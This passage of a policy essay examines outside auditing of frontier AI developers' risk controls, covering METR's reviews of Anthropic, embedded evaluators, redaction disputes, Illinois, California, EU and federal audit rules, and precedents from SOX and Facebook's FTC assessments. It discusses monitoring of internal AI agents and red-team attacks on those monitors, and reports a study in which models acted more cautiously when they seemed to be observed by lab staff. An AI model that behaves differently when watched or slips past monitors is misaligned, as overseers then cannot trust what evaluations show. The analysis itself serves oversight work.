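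The February report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic did not publish, including internal evaluations and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of it through other work but, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

Access to private material proved useful in the next round. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain. Anthropic's best estimate there was slightly under two, and it suspected that this was an overestimate, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In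 its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public text could not have made that comparison. However, METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it concerned.

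A reviewer who starts from a developer's report also tends to learn mainly about the risks the developer has thought of. For instance, nothing in Anthropic's February report would have prompted an outsider to ask about the filter that was off on its contractor platforms.

METR took a broader approach in a pilot assessment of AI agents that work inside the companies developing them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, which makes it closer to an examination of a period than a review of a single document. But that period was only one month, and METR assessed the risk from the agents, not whether each company's controls worked on every day of the month. METR separately attacked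 Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, and METR's *Featured Research* dates that work to 26 March. Such attacks test a control's design more directly than reading a report about it does.

### Four levels of assurance

"METR reviewed it" can mean several things. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how thoroughly a conclusion was checked. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

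| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of one system | Much of what the company supplies | Peak of current practice, and proposed baseline for all advanced developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the whole company | Fewer of the company's statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
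| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks, in greater depth | Less again | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Nothing that would let such a deception succeed | Not yet feasible |

The top two levels cannot yet be reached, for both technical and organisational reasons. For example, an examiner may want to rule out that a developer runs agents on a group of computers missing from its session list. The job scheduler's list isn't enough, because the developer operates the scheduler. The examiner would need an independent count of the company's chips and a way to match each chip's work to a logged session, preferably without learning trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share, but someone would then have to vouch for those systems. They ask governments,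 philanthropists and developers to fund work on the missing methods, and the leading developers to try them out early.

On this scale, METR's reviews of single chapters would probably count as AAL-1. Its longer work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 used company-wide data and interviews, and may approach AAL-2 in the access it had. In both cases the evidence came from Anthropic, so neither could rule out deception by the company.

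Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying and auditing, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, either. A good score on an alignment benchmark might mean only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

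Her objection is strong against an outside opinion that a developer's controls are adequate to prevent loss of control, but weaker against claims about how the controls operated. An examiner could use auditors' existing methods to test claims such as "The monitor read 99.9 per cent of the sessions on this list between January and March", but developers seldom make them.

### Evaluators inside the company

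On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the slowdown. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei promised evaluators at Anthropic the same kind of access as its own risk teams, and the right to publish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would give outsiders similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. More than a month later OpenAI had not presented a plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

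On 18 September, Anthropic announced Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate and attack models, assess their alignment and test controls. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The partnership is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

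The six outside researchers came from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted content. CNA mentions no end date for the arrangement.

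For a claim about a period, the main advantage of such a team is that it is there on ordinary days. It could turn up unannounced when half the reviewers are on holiday, or plant harmful sessions without telling the people who run the monitor. It could also be the outsider that keeps the fingerprints of the session log. Anthropic has neither promised nor ruled out any of this in its published terms.

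The ban on customer data limits which controls the team can examine. METR could redo reviews of alerts about Anthropic's internal agents, because those sessions belong to the company. It could not read a sample of customers' requests to see what the misuse filter let through, and would have to rely on test attacks or on counts that Anthropic supplied. Privacy is a good reason for the ban, but an examiner could address that concern by having a small team with special clearance read a random sample under supervision, or by having a model screen the requests first.

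Models may behave differently depending on who is examining them. Krywko reports that in an August study, the nonprofit AI lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee, the models answered more cautiously and reasoned longer and more critically. Evaluators who use company accounts may look like employees to a model, and so may see it at its most careful. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples don't help anticipate new problems.

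Chiodo also told Krywko that embedded auditors make friends with the staff, which makes the company harder to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo insists that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Both points seem right. Banks' resident examiners face a similar problem, and rotating them is one way to address it. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between audit and industry in either direction.

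### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times, the letter sets three minimum conditions: no ownership or control by advanced AI developers, no other significant business with them, and no payment that depends on the findings.

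Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, although it wants the money to come eventually from governments or pooled funds. The letter doesn't forbid such payment if the amount is fixed in advance. The condition on other business is harder for Accenture to meet, because Accenture helps companies in many industries deploy AI. Whether Accenture qualifies depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic's products. A large contract also gives the evaluator an incentive to seek its renewal, whatever the payment terms. Financial auditors have the same incentive, and paying evaluators from a common fund would weaken it.

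METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its reviews, though AI companies give it access to models and free tokens to run them. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even without payment, METR depends on the developers it reviews for access, which it needs for its other research and which they can withdraw.

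Who chooses the examiner and the scope may matter more than who pays for the examination. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI decide who carries out the reviews. A developer that can pick the examiner, the chapter and the dates can steer even an honest examiner away from its weakest control. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. They also want auditors to be free to adjust the scope when they find something unexpected, and to set their own criteria instead of checking against the company's.

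### Who may publish

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outsiders, according to CNA. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report. In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge publicly. METR's embedded team is in the top tier, with access like an employee's and similar publication rights.

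If a company must approve a review before it is published, a favourable review is much weaker evidence, because readers can't know how many unfavourable ones the company held back. An examiner could reduce the problem by announcing each review before starting it, so that readers would at least know to ask about any that never appeared.

The reports that METR published on 5 November came from a project separate from the embedded team's work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the project began well before the embedding programme, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It took about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was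 probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times.

Under the terms of that project, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. By its own account, METR changed its view of what might slow Anthropic's progress several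 times as it received more detailed information, so a shorter visit might have ended with one of the earlier views.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, increasing the risks METR worries about. This argument is serious here because the evidence concerned how to speed up AI research. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must approve its Risk Reports, so his defence is hardly neutral.

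The embedded team's terms are better on paper. Krywko reports that under Amodei's proposal Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. However, "proprietary" could describe much of what Anthropic removed in November, so the new terms might produce a similarly redacted report. Evidence that a control operated should cause less conflict over redaction, because a competitor could learn little about training a better model from the share of sessions a monitor read or the number of days a filter was off. Details such as which teams the monitor misses could help an attacker, and the examiner could withhold those until the developer had closed the gap.

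### Whether enough examiners exist

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and compares them with the larger, rotating teams of examiners at big banks. He has seen security audits in which two people found real problems in the areas they reached and never looked at the rest.

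A shortage of people probably doesn't limit routine tests. Suppose an examiner re-performs 59 randomly chosen items for each of the nine kinds of risk control every quarter. If all 59 items for a control are clean, that is enough to put an upper limit of 5 per cent on its failure rate. At 20 minutes each, the 2,124 items a year would take one person about 700 hours, or roughly four months. Krell's concern is more convincing for the work before sampling, when somebody has to find out which products, teams and contractor platforms exist.

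Expertise is harder to find than auditors' time. In Chiodo's view, an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, since it cannot audit a role that none of its members understand. An accounting firm knows how to test whether alerts reached the right person, but its staff may not recognise a useful step towards a nerve agent. Evaluation firms such as METR know the models but have less practice in tracing thousands of records through a company. The more thorough reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe therefore combine the two kinds of firm, or pair accountants with specialists. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors fill gaps in their expertise through subcontractors and joint teams. They also propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialist endorsements, so that clients could tell which firms are competent to examine a particular control,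 such as a misuse filter or the access rules for model weights.

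## Laws and pledges that call for audits

No US law yet requires AI developers to let outsiders test their risk controls. Illinois will be the first state to require this, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing on the state's SB 315 by the law firm Skadden.

Seven other texts are relevant. California has three laws (SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405), New York has the RAISE Act, and members of Congress have proposed the FRONTIER Act. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security.

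| Text | Period covered | Criteria | Compliance or effectiveness | Treatment of deficiencies | Who signs | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | None stated | None yet | Whether controls are "operating as intended" | Company repairs them, board committee oversees | Not stated | Board committee |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit, no dates set | The Act's own duties, including compliance with the developer's framework | Compliance, plus an assessment of internal controls | Auditor describes "material deviations" and recommends improvements | Lead auditor | The public and state officials, with redactions |
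| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | No audit | – | – | – | – | – |
| California SB 813 | No audit required | State criteria for auditors, due by 1 January 2028 | Controls "necessary for compliance with state law" | None for developers' faults | Not stated | Auditors report their methods, not their findings, to the state |
| California AB 1405 | No audit required | Standards for registered auditors | – | – | – | – |
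| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Yearly | Federal minimum requirements and the developer's framework | Compliance | No grades in the sponsor's summary | Not in the summary | The public, with redactions, and federal and some state officials |
| FRONTIER Act, ongoing verification | Continuous | Whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | Effectiveness | Referral within 72 hours if catastrophe is imminent | Not in the summary | Commerce Department, in an emergency |
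| EU code of practice | Since the last yearly assessment | Developer's own framework | Both, in a self-assessment | Developer records breaches and corrections | No outside signer | EU's AI Office, on request |

### The White House Accord

Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord, a one-page document (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). It creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

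The companies that signed the White House AI accord promised four layers of controls and audits, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the accord. Each company will run internal controls that monitor its models and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and "an independent external auditor or evaluator" will do the same. An independent committee of the board will receive both sets of reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

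The arrangement resembles financial reporting, which also has internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But no officer has to certify that the controls worked. The commitments also don't specify how often the auditor must visit or what period the assessment must cover, so one visit might satisfy them.

"Operating as intended" is close to what auditors mean by operating effectiveness, so an outside auditor could use the phrase to examine a whole quarter of a monitor's records. But the auditor would then be judging the monitor by what the company intended. Anthropic's monitoring settings, for example, covered only 0.2 per cent of one category of its internal traffic. A monitor that read that share would have operated as intended, and the auditor would have no fault to report unless the assessment also covered whether the share was high enough. The promise that models will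 not hack other systems is stricter, because an auditor can compare it with what the models did.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", so criteria may come later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not yet name a common auditor or a single method of testing. Standards that six competitors settled in private would not have gone through the public comment that the SEC expects for financial control frameworks. Crowell & Moring say the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

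Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, or agree a scope that left out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, defined criteria, and independent review of the assessors' quality.

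The article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so rules of this kind would probably bring it business. Her reading of the text is still correct. A company could apply the words "auditor or evaluator" to an accounting firm, a research non-profit or the consultancy that built its monitor. She also accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals like herself are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

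It is hard to tell what the signatories have done since October, because the four commitments have no dates and don't require progress reports. METR's embedded team at Anthropic could count as outside assessment, but Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators before the Accord existed. Each signatory could easily remove some of the doubt by naming its outside auditor and the members of its board committee.

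The signatories committed to the four layers whether or not a law requires them, and acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Several states had already begun to do so.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies claim.

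Neither California nor New York requires developers to undergo an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Officials can compare a developer's published framework with its later disclosures, but no outsider has to sample alerts or check a list of sessions against a monitor's log. The firm also notes that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower provisions. The state therefore has one fewer source of evidence that doesn't pass through a company's management.

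On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors. The Office of Sen. McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls one of them, SB 813, a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessment of AI risks. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing risk, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

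SB 813 addresses several of Desai's objections. When it writes the criteria, the agency must consider whether an IVO has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and has "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed". An IVO may charge market rates but may not accept payment that depends on its findings. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking account of misrepresentations in its audit reports, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

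But the law expressly does not require any developer "to engage an IVO or to undergo a covered AI audit". A developer might still choose an audit for protection in court, since one performed to the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This modest incentive is likely to appeal most to companies that expect to pass.

### How the Illinois audit works

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in May 2026 by votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Section 10 contains the audit requirement.

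The requirement applies to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has raised billions but has little revenue is exempt, even if its model is dangerous.

From 1 January 2028, each large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with certain weapons, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.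 The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including securing model weights and managing risks from internal use, such as a model getting around oversight.

The audit duty begins on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer must then "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with section 10.

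**Who may audit.** The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The Act does not require accreditation, rotation or a waiting period. It also does not expressly bar a firm that helped build the controls, although a large consulting contract might count as a financial interest.

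The developer picks its auditor. California's criteria for IVOs could help it choose, but they are due the same day the Illinois duty begins, so there may be few or no designated IVOs when the first audits start.

The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. The developer may require on-site review and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These limits protect secrets, but auditors normally keep working papers so that others can check their conclusions. If an auditor couldn't take notes on the session logs, a later reviewer would have little evidence to work from.

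**What the report must contain.** The auditor must give:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10
- any "material deviations", with an explanation, the reason for each, and recommendations
- "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has named senior staff and given them enough authority
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
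- the people involved, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

No executive of the developer has to sign anything comparable. But the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. That rule would cover a chief executive's published statement that the company had followed its framework all year.

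Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

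Even the report that officials have a right to request may be redacted. But the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. The Act gives the auditor no say over the redactions and, unlike METR's embedded team at Anthropic, no right to dispute them in public.

Only the attorney general can sue under the law, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to commission the audit and failing to follow the company's own framework. For a company that barely falls under the law, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. There is no fine for an unfavourable audit report, but the report could give the attorney general evidence for a case.

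### A year under the Illinois law

Suppose a developer's framework, published on 1 January 2028, promises that a monitor will read every session of its internal agents. The monitor stops on 1 March and engineers repair it on 1 June. An auditor examines calendar year 2028 and delivers a report on 15 March 2029.

The auditor would have to consider the 92 days even though the monitor was working again by December, because the Illinois audit concerns compliance with continuing duties and the Act has no provision that lets a repair cancel an earlier breach. In this respect the audit is closer to a SOC 2 Type 2 report than to a Sarbanes-Oxley audit.

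The auditor must then decide whether the lapse was a "material deviation", a term the Act does not define, and whether the company still "substantially complied". Two auditors could reach different conclusions. The Act also has no equivalent of the three grades of deficiency, so a report could list a broken monitor and a late web page as deviations without distinguishing their severity.

The developer would have to publish by 14 April 2029, more than 13 months after the monitor stopped. Officials might have learned earlier, because large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, but the definition mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale,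 so a monitor merely being off would not qualify.

The Act requires an audit every year but does not say that the audit must cover 12 months or when the auditor must finish. On a narrow reading, an auditor hired in December 2028 could satisfy the requirement by examining only that month's procedures. The attorney general could prevent this by clarifying that the periods covered by consecutive audits should have no gap between them.

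The developer's promises determine whether the audit would show that its controls were effective. Skadden read the requirement as an audit of compliance and an assessment of "internal controls for compliance", and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes a test of substantial compliance. On that reading, the auditor need not judge whether the developer's monitor would catch an agent stealing model weights. But because the developer must comply with its own framework, the auditor can test each specific promise in it, though the fines give companies a reason to keep those promises vague.

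A developer can also change the framework during the year, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days if the change is material. The Act doesn't specify how an auditor should treat a promise that the developer dropped partway through the year. The sensible course is to test each version for the months it was in force.

Large developers must run an anonymous reporting process for whistleblowers, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. An auditor could use the list of reports, which the team running the monitor did not write, to find what is missing from the other records.

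### The EU's code of practice

Companies can sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories write a framework and, while a model is on the market, assess at least once a year whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. The assessment covers any breaches since the previous one and the corrections needed.

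The code covers a continuous period more clearly than the Illinois text does, because each assessment starts where the last one stopped. Its weakness is that the company assesses itself. The code calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, but they evaluate models, which provides evidence about a model's capabilities and the design of its controls at a particular time. The code does not call for a yearly outside audit like the one the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms.

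### The FRONTIER Act

The bill in Congress would separate the two questions that the Illinois audit combines. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, large developers would undergo an annual independent audit of their compliance with the Act's transparency duties. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed IVO for "ongoing assessment" of whether their framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations achieve an acceptable level of risk.

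The thresholds depend on both revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. The lower tier would include some of the well-funded start-ups that Illinois exempts.

This bill is the only text that would make an outsider judge continuously whether a developer's controls are good enough. The IVO could see unredacted records "at any time", so it could check a monitor in the week it failed instead of months later. The summary defines acceptable mitigation as "risk mitigation adequate to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". That criterion would be hard to apply because nobody can reliably estimate the benefits or the risk, and it could allow more danger from a very profitable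 or useful model. An IVO would probably need narrower, measurable criteria before anyone could compare its opinions across companies. The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks, which might include some of these criteria.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The summary describes no grades for less serious faults, so it is unclear who would learn that a monitor had been off for three months if this had not created an imminent catastrophic risk.

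Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. If a court treated the 92 days of the broken monitor as one continuing violation, the maximum would be $92 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The Under Secretary would license and oversee the IVOs, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year on how independent the IVOs were from the AI industry. These provisions address the gap that Desai found in the Accord.

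The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Its sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. Illinois already has a softer arrangement, in which the state can designate a federal law with equivalent audits and accept compliance with that law instead of its own.

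In late October 2026, Crowell & Moring said the bill was still under consideration in Congress. If it passed in its present form before 2028, the first Illinois audits would probably not take place. Federal audits could not begin until the Under Secretary issued rules on frameworks and on licensing IVOs, which the bill would require within 180 days.

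## How period audits have fared in other fields

No auditor will deliver a report under the Illinois law before 2028, so nobody yet knows how much assurance a clean report on an AI developer's controls will give. US accountants have given yearly opinions on financial controls since 2004. Assessors have vouched for Facebook's privacy controls over two-year periods, and auditors now examine Europe's largest online platforms every year. In each field, later events partly show how good the opinions were.

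### Opinions on financial controls

The usual test of a section 404 opinion is a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. If weak controls let the original error through, the company should have reported a material weakness at the time. Rice and Weber studied such companies in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012). Only about a third had acknowledged the weakness while their accounts were wrong, and the share fell over time. Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they were large, needed outside capital or paid their auditor more for other services. The first two conditions apply to leading AI developers, which are large and often raise capital.

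Most clean audit opinions can hold up even when auditors miss most of the companies with weak controls, because restatements are uncommon. Suppose 40 of 1,000 companies have weak controls that will lead to a restatement, and in their yearly reports auditors flag 13 of them and no others. Of the 987 companies with clean reports, 27 will restate, or 2.7 per cent. Without any reports, an investor would have expected 4 per cent. A regulator could truthfully say that 97 per cent of clean opinions had held up, although the auditors missed two thirds of the weak companies. Severe AI incidents should be rarer than restatements, so a run of clean reports without a disaster would be even weaker evidence that auditors can find weak controls.

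In *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk and Cost of Equity*, Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2009) found that companies with reported control faults were riskier and that investors demanded a higher return for holding their shares. When the state of a company's controls changed, for example because the auditor confirmed a repair, that return moved by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. This gives companies a reason to repair faults, but also a reason to avoid finding them.

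Researchers can study what an auditor adds to management's own assessment by looking at the small companies that Congress exempted from the auditor's opinion. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that these companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. The estimated costs were $719 million in lower earnings at companies that left faults unrepaired, and a $935 million fall in market value that was delayed because investors had not been told the truth. These costs are much less certain than the savings, since the researchers had to infer which companies had hidden a weakness. The finding that costs exceeded savings still matters for AI, where most of what the public has is management's own statements.

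Auditors' opinions can also lack support. The PCAOB reported in 2012 that in 46 of the 309 audits it had inspected at the largest firms, or 15 per cent, the firm gave an opinion on controls without enough evidence. In 39 of those 46, the firm also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. The share of audits with unsupported opinions on controls rose to 22 per cent in the next year's inspections. The PCAOB picks riskier audits to inspect, so the average audit was probably better, and an unsupported opinion may still be correct. Investors could learn of the problem only because the PCAOB inspected the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

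Audits are weakest where managers set out to deceive. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Auditors revealed about 10 per cent of them, fewer than employees did. Most of these cases predate section 404, so they are better evidence about audits of accounts than about audits of controls. They still suggest that a law on AI audits should be paired with protection for whistleblowers.

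### Facebook's privacy programme

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, settled charges that Facebook had deceived its users. People could choose to share posts only with friends, but Facebook passed that information to the makers of apps that those friends used. The settlement required a privacy programme and an independent assessment of it every two years. According to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), the assessor had to certify that the controls were effective and had "so operated throughout the operating period".

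That claim covers a whole period, so these assessments are a close precedent for the reports an AI developer might commission. Much of their text is secret, but Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, thinks they were probably SOC 2 engagements.

The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) assessed Facebook's controls over the two years to 11 February 2017 and concluded that they had worked throughout. During those two years, Facebook learned that a researcher had broken its rules by passing users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Its executives knew by December 2015, according to CBS News, more than a year before PwC reported. The SEC (2019) put the number of users whose data was passed on at about 30 million, while EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of PwC's report, put it at 87 million.

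Investors did not find out about the misuse of data either. The SEC alleged that until March 2018 Facebook's filings presented it as a hypothetical risk when it had already happened. Anthropic's prospectus similarly leaves it unclear whether failures of the company's classifiers are hypothetical or have already happened.

### How the assessment came out clean

PwC judged the controls against a list that Facebook had written. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes PwC's opinion as "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". In a letter about the previous assessment, Facebook (2015) told the FTC that the programme consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls. Gray shows how undemanding such lists could be with the example of Google, whose assessor, under a similar order, checked seven points,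 including that the company had a written privacy programme and employees working on it.

She considers this method circular, and quotes a security expert who compares a similar kind of certification to a high jumper designing the bar. The FTC's privacy cases have usually come from problems that a company overlooked or didn't properly disclose to consumers, and an assessor who starts from the company's own list will rarely find those.

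PwC may have given a reasonable answer to the fairly narrow question the FTC asked. Gray points out that the FTC's order required a programme "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, which is less than a requirement to protect privacy.

In the Cambridge Analytica case, the most important controls were those over outside developers. The Justice Department alleged that Facebook generally did not vet developers before giving them access to data, and only had them tick a box to accept its rules. An assessor could sample thousands of developers, find a ticked box for every one, and record no deviations without learning whether the developers followed the rules. Compliance depended on enforcement, which the government said was inadequate and influenced by how much money a developer brought in.

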